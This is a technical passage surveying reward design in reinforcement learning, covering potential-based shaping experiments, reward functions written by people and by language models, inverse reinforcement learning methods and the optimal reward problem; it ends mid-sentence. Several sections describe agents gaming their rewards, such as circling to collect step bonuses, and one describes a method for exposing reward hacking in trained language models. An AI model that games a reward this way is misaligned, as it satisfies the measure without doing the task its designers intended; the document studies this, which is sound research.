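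Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid from one corner to the other through a single opening, in either a wall or a line of lava that ended the episode. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 area around it. It learned with PPO, a common method that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps, and received objective reward only at the goal. They compared no shaping with two potentials, the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal and the negative of the length of the shortest path around obstacles. They chose the main comparisons in advance and ran each condition ten times. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training.

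| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The shortest-path potential clearly helped on the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. With the larger view, though, its advantage over no shaping was only just statistically significant. The straight-line potential often directed agents toward the lava and was no better than no shaping. On the wall task, unshaped agents already did well, so shaping could improve little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed them down, and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task.

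An ordinary bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away, did far worse than either potential. The agent failed to learn in all 20 runs and went round in loops. So the potential-based form does protect against the looping seen in the bicycle experiment. But the potential that helped most required the complete map and the precomputed shortest path from every square, which is close to knowing V* in advance.

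### Why the same optimum can mean different learning

The invariance theorem is about the discounted sum of rewards over a whole episode. PPO learns from shorter stretches, and the same total can be spread over the episode in very different ways.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled their potentials to be −1 at the start, and the theorem required them to be 0 wherever the episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into the lava earns a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Dying is never optimal, because an agent that reaches the goal collects the same discounted shaping total as one that dies, plus the objective reward. But an agent that has just begun to learn hasn't yet found the objective reward, and it receives a large shaping reward for entering the lava. With the larger view, 53%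 of early training episodes under the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

Standing still has a similar effect. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at its starting distance earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. Without discounting, this adds up to 3.24 over the full 324 steps, far more than the objective reward for reaching the goal, which is at most 1. With discounting, it adds up to about 0.96, slightly less than the 1 that an agent earns from shaping alone by reaching the goal. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total than successful ones, roughly 2.6 against 2.1.

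Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the small rewards for standing still explained the failures. They added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings, which makes the shaping reward for standing still negative. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the small rewards cannot be the whole cause. The network that estimates values during training may also be a cause, though they did not test this. Wiewiora's proof assumes a separate table entry for every state. An agent that sees only 25 squares often cannot tell how far it is from the goal, so its network cannot subtract the right potential.

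According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to a potential measurably changed how well neural networks learned. In theory, the constant should make no difference.

Similar problems appear in safety tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trained agents in a grid world with a rule about what they must do after entering certain squares. A finite-state automaton tracked how close the agent was to breaking the rule. The researchers tried two shaping terms based on the automaton's state. One used values that a planning program had computed for each automaton state, and the other used the number of steps back to the starting state.

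Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two potentials on only one task, where the computed values, the more principled choice, did worse. They made learning slightly unstable for an agent with a separate backup policy for avoiding danger, and the agent settled on a worse policy. They led an agent using ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for violations to stay safe but earn no reward. Counting steps improved the results for both agents, although this potential is infinite once the agent has broken the rule and so does not meet the theorem's requirement of a bounded potential.

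### Rewards that people write

Most published rewards do not use potentials. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars and applied eight sanity checks wherever the papers gave enough detail. They found flaws in nearly all of the reward functions. One check is for shaping that could change the optimal policy. Another calculates how often a car could crash before it would score lower than a parked car. For example, if a reward function gives 1 for each kilometre and −100 for a crash, a car that crashes every 150 kilometres scores higher than one that stays parked, even though the crash penalty may seem heavy to the designer.

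*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 30 reinforcement learning practitioners designed rewards for a small task. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the experimenters judged it by how much of the time it was not hungry. The practitioners typically wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and tried again. Some of their rewards worked well with one learning algorithm and its settings but poorly with others.

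Many participants also scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being both hungry and thirsty, so a designer might give it 0.5. An agent can then earn 0.5 at every step by staying beside the water and never eating, which may be more than it would earn by walking back and forth between food and water. The participants were experienced and the problem was tiny, so the same mistake seems likely in larger problems, where it is harder to see.

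### Rewards that language models write

Language models can now write reward functions as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and trained PPO agents on the reward it wrote. They either used the model's first attempt or ran a short trial, sent the model the results with a diagnosis of what might be wrong, and let it revise the reward up to three times.

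On a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2% without shaping, 58% with the model's first attempt and 98% after revision. A reward designed by a person reached 100%. On a harder task in a corridor with a locked room, the revised rewards reached 87%, compared with 29% for the person's. But on a task with a gap in a line of lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping, 38% with the first attempt and 54% after revision. The 58% on the key task is an average over the model's first rewards, some of which worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

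Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the rewards the model wrote. Some got the environment wrong, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stood for different actions. Others rewarded routine behaviour. One gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In the 1998 bicycle experiment, a reward written by people had the same fault.

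The reason revision helped is less clear. Success on the corridor task was 12% when the model received only the numerical results and a request to improve, and 71% when it also received a fixed list of common faults, with no diagnosis of the particular reward. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the list, which the model could have had before its first attempt. In a further test, Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same list and a full description of the environment for every first attempt. None of the six differences between first and revised rewards was then statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

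This procedure does not ensure that the rewards are potential-based, so it does not guarantee policy invariance. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which behaviour is best. The designer has to test whether it does, as she would with a reward she wrote herself.

### Potentials from pictures

A model can also supply the potential without changing the objective reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed a small model that handles both pictures and text pairs of images from a simulated robot's camera. They asked it which image was closer to a goal, such as opening a drawer, and trained a network to give the preferred images higher scores. They mapped these scores to between 0 and 0.9 and used them as the potential for shaping, which they set to zero at the end of an episode.

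The model answered poorly, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across the seven tasks, where always choosing the same position would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, it picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Yet agents shaped by these answers learned faster than unshaped ones on all five tasks where the accuracy was above chance, and slightly faster on the other two. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned scores directly to the objective reward, rather than through a potential, agents did about as well on two of the five tasks but settled on worse behaviour on the other three.

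To test how accurate the answers needed to be, they replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Shaping began to make learning more efficient when about 60% of the answers were correct. Even when every answer was wrong, agents learned to open the door, although they tended to start more slowly than unshaped ones. This is the best practical argument for potentials in the recent literature, because advice that is wrong 40% of the time can help when used as a potential but would be dangerous if used to set the agent's goals. However, the main comparisons used only five runs for each method, and the tasks all had an objective reward that a programmer could write in one line.

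The potential changed as new answers came in, and Müller and Kudenko recomputed all the stored shaping rewards after each update. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies. According to Bahrpeyma's analysis, recomputing both potential terms in each shaping reward produces a sequence of tasks with fixed potentials, rather than one task with a changing potential. Each task has the same optimal policies as the original, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will reach an optimal policy.

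### Rewards for the steps of a proof

Language models that solve mathematical problems are often trained with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, and a long attempt that goes wrong in its last line receives the same 0 as one that was nonsense from the start. Rewards for individual steps are therefore a kind of shaping. They often come from a second network that rates each step. Training this network requires many labelled examples, and its ratings can be wrong.

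In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to score each step of a model's proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports where errors occur. The model writes several complete proofs of the same theorem. Every tactic in a correct proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error receive a fixed score, d₁, and the rest receive another, d₂. Tactics after the error count as failures even if Lean accepts them, because the model wrote them as a continuation of a broken proof.

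The training method then subtracts the success rate of the group of proofs from each score. It applies the result to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the tactic, in addition to the usual signal for whether the whole proof succeeded. With 64 attempts at each theorem, this training raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and left it at about 19% on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems. A second model improved by less than one point on each. Kim and Yun report that training with step-level scores works better in most settings than training on the final verdict alone, but the gains are small.

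They describe their scores as a "discrete approximation" of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that the model can still complete the proof so far. The exact guarantee does not apply. Under true shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at every ending, all attempts at a theorem receive the same total shaping reward. But if d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0, a failed proof with ten sound tactics before its first error receives 2, and one with a single sound tactic receives 0.2. The training method also credits each tactic with only its own score and ignores later ones, so it does not maximise the sum of rewards over a whole proof, as the shaping guarantee assumes.

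The difference matters most for tactics that are valid but useless. A potential equal to the chance of completing the proof would give no reward for a tactic that leaves this chance unchanged. Lean accepts any logically sound tactic, so even a useless one receives d₁ in a failed proof. On a theorem that the model never proves, the group's success rate is zero, and any positive d₁ encourages the model to write more such tactics.

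## Inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrations since 2004

Lean can check every step of a proof, but no similar program can tell whether someone drives well or has written a good poem. For such tasks, a record of what experts do may be the best evidence of the objective reward. Ng and Russell's method of 2000 assumes that the expert always acts optimally. If a courier goes round the lawn on nine trips out of ten and crosses it on the tenth, this assumption implies that the courier's c is exactly 2. That seems wrong for someone who nearly always avoids the grass.

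### Matching the expert without finding her reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had a more modest goal, which was to find a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert's under the expert's own reward, without necessarily identifying that reward. Their main example was driving on a highway.

As in 2000, the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

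μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return of the policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return for any weights. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, their expected returns differ by at most ε.

In the delivery robot example, the features are the number of steps and the number of lawn crossings. The courier who goes around the lawn nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 steps and 0.1 crossings per trip. A robot that takes the long route with probability 0.9 on each trip has the same averages, so it earns the same average reward as the courier for any value of c.

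To find such a policy in a large task, the program uses a loop like the one in Ng and Russell's third algorithm. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to its list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. For any permitted weights, at least one policy on the list then scores within ε of the expert or better, so at least one is good enough under her true reward. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the program can mix them at random, as in the robot's case.

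Abbeel and Ng proved that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and a maximum possible return of 10, their conservative bound requires about 12,000 demonstrations to come within 1 of the expert's return with 95% confidence.

Their driving experiment used one two-minute demonstration of each driving style. The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they chose a policy for each style by inspection.

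The learned policies resembled the demonstrations. The nasty driver spent 11.7% of the time in collisions and the policy learned from it 13.3%, while the nice driver and its learned policy had almost none. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one, although the theory gives no guarantees about individual weights. The experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement, because there was no true reward to score the policies against and a person chose among them. In slides also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge describes later uses on a four-legged robot crossing rough ground, a car in a parking lot and a helicopter performing aerobatics.

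A robot that matches an expert also copies her mistakes. If c is really 3, the courier's average return is 4.9. The robot that takes each route as often as she does gets the same, although it could get 5 by always going round.

### A probability for every reward

To do better than the expert, a program needs some account of how she goes wrong. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that she follows Boltzmann choice:

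P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b))

The parameter α measures how reliable the expert is. At α = 0 she acts at random, and as α grows her actions approach optimal ones. The observer starts with a prior distribution over rewards and uses this formula with Bayes' theorem to update it after each observed action.

With α = 1, a courier at the depot goes round the lawn with probability 1/(1 + e^(2 − c)). Suppose the observer starts with c uniform between 0 and 6. Seeing her go round once raises the observer's average for c from 3 to about 3.8. If she never made mistakes, it would rise to 4. After nine trips round and one across, the average is about 4.3.

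Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot unsure of the reward should follow the optimal policy for the average reward. This holds because expected return is linear in the rewards, which Chajewska and her co-authors had relied on for utilities in 2000. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case of their approach, returning the most probable reward when the expert is optimal, her whole policy is known, and the prior favours rewards near zero.

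The average is hard to compute because each candidate reward needs its own Q*. Their program, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps through the possible rewards and re-solves the task only when a step changes the best policy. A later method, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), steps through Q-values instead, because getting a reward from Q-values takes much less computation than the reverse. It scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous states.

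Ramachandran and Amir compared the Bayesian method with the linear program on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of flawed expert. One was a Q-learner stopped before it had finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones.

### Actions as answers

In the standard gamble, an analyst infers a person's utility from a choice between lotteries. Choosing an action in a Markov decision process is also a choice between lotteries, over future returns. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) therefore formulates inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation from behaviour. Unlike the analyst, the observer cannot decide which choices the demonstrator faces, so the courier's usual round may never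 include the one that would determine c.

They also treated the agent's reliability as unknown and gave it its own prior, so their program infers both what the agent wants and how good it is at getting it. This can lead to policies better than the agent's. If the program infers that c is about 4.2 and that the courier's tenth trip was a mistake, the robot goes round on every trip and earns 5 each time, while the courier averages 4.78.

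Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on random tasks and mazes, averaging over 100 runs, with demonstrators who chose actions by a Boltzmann rule. The policies from their basic method consistently beat the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Policies from the linear program of 2000, PolicyWalk and a game-theoretic method did not beat the demonstrator's on average, and were often much worse. But the demonstrators in these tests made the kind of errors that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's method assumes. People also procrastinate and misjudge what they will want later, and a method that models only random errors will treat such habits as preferences.

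### Maximum entropy

Feature matching does not determine a single policy, since different mixtures of routes can have the same feature counts. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's counts, so that it adds no other preference among routes.

Let ζ be a trajectory, f(ζ) its feature totals and f̃ the expert's average totals. The program looks for probabilities P(ζ) that maximise the entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to two constraints: the average of f(ζ) must equal f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. With Lagrange multipliers θ and ν for the constraints, setting the derivative for each P(ζ) to zero gives

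−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + ν = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all trajectories. If we read the multipliers θ as reward weights, then θ · f(ζ) is the return of trajectory ζ, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return.

The weights that satisfy the constraints also maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is

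L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the sum of f(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the average of f(ζ) under the model. The gradient is therefore the expert's feature counts minus the model's:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

If the expert brakes more often than the model does, training raises the reward for braking. At the maximum of L, the model's counts match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies. When actions have predictable results, L has no lower peaks where training could get stuck.

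For the courier, the returns are 5 and 7 − c, so the model goes round with probability 1/(1 + e^(2 − c)). Starting from c = 2, the model crosses the lawn on half its trips and the courier on a tenth, so the gradient raises c. It reaches zero when the odds of going round are 9 to 1:

e^(c − 2) = 9, so c = 2 + ln 9 ≈ 4.2

This estimate depends on the tenth trip. If the courier always went round, every increase in c would make her behaviour more probable, so the estimate would grow without limit unless the designer added a prior or a penalty on large weights.

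With only two routes, the maximum-entropy model is the same as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with α = 1. The two differ when routes branch. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that applies Boltzmann choice at each junction gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, merely because of where the routes divide.

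Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Listing every route was impossible, so the program worked backwards from the destination, using a version of the Bellman equation that sums over actions instead of taking the maximum. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53.0% of 7,403 unseen trips, compared with 50.8% for the junction-by-junction model and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route.

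### When outcomes are random

In a task with random outcomes, each trajectory depends partly on luck, for which the expert should get neither credit nor blame. The 2008 paper weights each trajectory by exp(return) times the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. The weight of an action is then the average of exp(return) over its outcomes, which favours gambles. Suppose one action always returns 1 and another returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their weights are e ≈ 2.72 and (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 61% of the time, although both actions have the same average return.

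Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which lets each choice depend only on what the agent knows when making it. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q_soft), where

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a))

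The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the safe action and the gamble each have a probability of one half.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the usual models assume an expert who cares only about the average return, whereas real people may also care about risk. They expect that most people choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that gives €150 or nothing would be more willing to gamble if they already had €1,000 in their wallet. A function of the current state alone cannot describe this, so a standard method will wrongly attribute the expert's caution to the reward. Lazzati and Metelli add a utility function that represents the expert's attitude to risk, but their algorithms learn it only when the reward is already known.

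### Neural networks and adversarial training

A designer who cannot list the right features can use a neural network to compute the reward. The gradient has the same form, but in a large task with unknown dynamics, the average over the model's trajectories cannot be calculated exactly. Guided cost learning, introduced by Finn and others in 2016, estimates this average from samples. It trains a policy on the current reward, samples trajectories from that policy, corrects for the difference between the policy and the model, and updates the reward.

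In the same year, Ho and Ermon turned the procedure into a game called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), training can be unstable, and when experts use several strategies, the policy may blend them into behaviour that no expert would show.

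GAIL doesn't produce a reward that anyone can reuse. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so it outputs ½ for every action. Fu and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator a particular form, adapting a proposal by Finn and others:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

The program learns only f, since π, the policy's probability for the action, is already known. The policy trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π. Maximising this reward means maximising f while keeping the policy's choices varied, as in the maximum causal entropy model. When D reaches ½ everywhere, f equals ln π for the expert's policy, which is Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). This is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the state's overall value.

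### Separating the reward from the potential

The advantage is a valid reward for the original task, but it transfers poorly to other environments. For the delivery robot with c = 3, and ignoring the entropy bonus, it equals the shaped reward with V* as the potential. This is 0 for every step along the pavement and −1 for the first step onto the lawn. If mud makes some steps on the pavement fail, so that going round takes 8 steps on average, then going round has a return of 2 and crossing has a return of 4, so the robot should cross. But a robot trained on the old advantages still goes round, because it gets 0 for each attempted step on the pavement and −1 for the first step onto the lawn.

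This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which holds for all transition probabilities but requires a shaping reward that depends on the state where the agent actually arrives. A learned reward f(s, a) contains the potential of the state where the action led under the original dynamics. When the dynamics change, the shaping term is no longer a difference of potentials along the agent's path.

Fu and colleagues' solution, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits f into two networks:

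f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb any potential, and g is the reward to keep. Their proof that this recovers the true reward assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the true reward r depends only on the state. At the optimum, f equals the advantage, so for every possible step from s to s′

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is V_soft for the expert's task. Collecting the terms for s′ on one side gives

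γ[h(s′) − V(s′)] = [r(s) − V(s)] − [g(s) − h(s)]

The right side does not depend on s′, so h − V must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If chains of states with shared predecessors connect all the states, h − V equals the same constant k everywhere. Substituting this back gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k, so the learned reward is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value function plus k.

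A one-way corridor fails the condition that states be connected, because each square has only one successor, though letting the robot stand still in any square would fix this. The restriction to states matters too, because a reward that matches a state-only true reward under all dynamics must itself depend only on the state, as Fu and colleagues proved.

In their hardest test, the program learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied with GAIL scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward therefore still worked on the damaged body, but it led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

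When the dynamics did not change, AIRL's advantage over GAIL disappeared. On the undamaged ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, and on the half-cheetah running task they scored 1,643 and 1,840. The state-only version of AIRL scored only 892 on the half-cheetah, so the restriction that helps a reward transfer to new dynamics can hurt performance when the dynamics stay the same.

### Route choice in Google Maps

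*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published deployment of inverse reinforcement learning. It addressed the same problem as the work on Pittsburgh taxis, using 110 million recorded trips to learn a reward for every road segment in a worldwide network of 200 million states. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and training the final system took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

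They needed a reward because every trip has its own destination. A table of actions would need a separate entry for each combination of place and destination. One set of segment rewards serves all destinations, and an ordinary route-finding program can use it to find routes quickly.

Their algorithm assumes that drivers weigh all possible routes for the next few road segments and then take the best route from there. The algorithm becomes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning if drivers look ahead without limit, and the Bayesian version if they look ahead one segment. Looking ahead ten segments was slightly more accurate than either and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

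A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. Compared with travel times plus hand-tuned penalties, the learned rewards raised accuracy for cars worldwide from about 43% of trips to 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters in the test cities, the gain was 24.1%. The new algorithm accounts for little of this, since it beat the next-best inverse method by only 0.4% and 0.2%. Much more came from giving every road segment its own adjustable reward. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the error. Correcting the map in this way improves the directions but provides little evidence of what drivers value.

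The demonstrations also came from people who were using the app's navigation. Some presumably took a road because the app suggested it, and a model trained on their trips would count that choice as a preference.

### Training language models from demonstrations

Developers usually teach a language model from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which copies experts by raising the probability of each word in their answers. The model is trained on text that experts wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers have recently tried inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative, particularly where no program can check the answers.

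*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for being right and the policy for fooling it. The underlying gradient is again an expert term minus a policy term. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess once the policy became good, and its guesses would be useless as rewards.

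Compared with the best methods that also lacked a checker, this training raised accuracy by 13.7% on a number puzzle and 8.2% on general mathematics, and raised the win rate against experts' poems, as judged by GPT-5, by 19.1%. On the puzzle, it nearly matched training with a real checker. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) apply adversarial training to the reasoning itself and infer a reward for its individual steps from experts' written chains of thought.

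In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) wanted a reward people could read. They described each answer with eight numbers, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its length and its mix of topics. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers, and used its score as the reward. The demonstrations were answers GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children. The table shows how often, excluding ties, a separate judge model preferred the trained 3-billion-parameter model's answers to the original's.

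| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Copying beat the learned reward with 4,000 demonstrations but lost to it with 500. Combining the two did best in both cases, though with 500 demonstrations it barely improved on the reward alone. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after copying reduced the win rate to 73.8%, so the demonstrations contained information about how to balance these qualities that the scores lacked.

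### Reading rewards out of trained models

The expert can also be a language model whose training someone wants to audit. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training on human feedback. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by the exponential of a reward, up to a factor that depends only on the question. If training made one answer nine times as likely and left another answer to the same question unchanged, their rewards differ by ln 9. To estimate the reward, the method trains a network to pick out one answer by the trained model from among several by the original. The aim is to expose reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

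Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs of answers that the extracted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. On models trained to avoid toxic language, this gave better rewards than standard inverse reinforcement learning, and the rewards were also more effective for retraining a model. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) searches for objectives, described in words, on which scores change predictably across saved versions of a model from one training run. For a model trained to summarise, one such objective was conciseness.

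In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search keeps those that best explain the expert's behaviour on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phones. An engineer can read such a function and correct a mistake in it, which is hard to do with millions of network weights.

### When copying is enough

Copying demonstrated actions is simpler than these methods, and for a long time it was also more reliable. Its best-known weakness is that errors accumulate. If a program that copies actions has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of straying from the situations in the demonstrations, and is then lost for the rest of the task, it wastes about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites this quadratic growth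 as a reason to prefer inverse reinforcement learning for language models. But GAIL also avoids much of the problem, because its policy practises in the environment and learns to recover from its own errors. The argument therefore supports practising in the environment, which doesn't require inferring a reusable reward.

Inferring a reusable reward is worth the effort when the task or the agent will change. Google's drivers have new destinations every day, and Fu and colleagues' ant lost the use of two legs. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for steps of reasoning, adds that a developer can combine a recovered reward with others to teach a model new skills. Inferring a reward can also take fewer demonstrations than copying if the reward is simpler than the behaviour it explains. On a 128-by-128 grid, Abbeel and Ng's program needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance,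 far fewer than a program that copied the expert's moves. When demonstrations are plentiful and the task won't change, it usually makes sense to start with copying.

Even when the task does change, the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how well the expert's mistakes are modelled. If roadworks lengthen the pavement route to 8 steps, the robot should go round only if c is at least 5. A robot that copies the courier still goes round nine times in ten. A robot that uses the maximum-entropy estimate of 4.2 crosses the grass, expecting a return of 2.8 instead of 2. But that estimate assumes α = 1. If the courier is less reliable and α is ½, the same ten trips imply a c of about 6.4, so going round is better, as the robot that copies her usually does.

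## Separating the designer's goal from the agent's reward, since 2009

A designer who has learned from questions or from a courier's trips that the lawn penalty c is 3 will usually give her robot a penalty of 3, but a robot that plans badly may do better with a different number. Suppose it looks only four steps ahead and can leave the depot only by the lawn or the pavement. The door is three steps away across the lawn, so crossing appears to return 7 − 3 = 4. By the pavement the door is five steps away, beyond the robot's view, so going round appears to return −4. The robot therefore crosses the lawn, although going round really returns 5. If the designer exaggerates the damage to the lawn by setting the penalty at 12, crossing appears to return −5 and the robot goes round, as she wants.

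### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed a general framework for choosing such rewards, intended to cover animals as well as machines. A year later, Singh and colleagues developed an evolutionary version in which fitness replaces the designer's goal. Natural selection favours animals whose internal rewards, such as the relief of hunger, tend to lead to offspring, even though animals don't choose food by estimating how many descendants they will have.

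Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, state the problem compactly. Let R_O be the objective reward, and let U_O(h) be its average over a history h, the record of everything the agent observes and does. An agent A that acts on a reward R in an environment M produces each history with some probability. The optimal reward is the one that produces the best histories by the designer's standard:

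R* = argmax over R of E[U_O(h)], where h comes from agent A with reward R in M

The objective reward, R_O, evaluates behaviour, and the agent's reward guides it. Designers usually use one function for both, which Sorg and colleagues call confounding the two goals. They grant that this makes design much simpler, since a designer who separates the goals has to choose a second function. But if she includes R_O among the rewards R she considers, the best of them serves her at least as well as R_O does.

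Like reward shaping, the optimal reward problem takes R_O as known, but its solution also depends on the agent's limitations, as Bratman and colleagues point out.

### A bird looking for worms

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bird in a 3 by 3 grid, where walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise.

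In the first experiment the bird sees the whole grid but plans only d steps ahead. When the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random. The agent's reward therefore adds a second term to the reward for eating:

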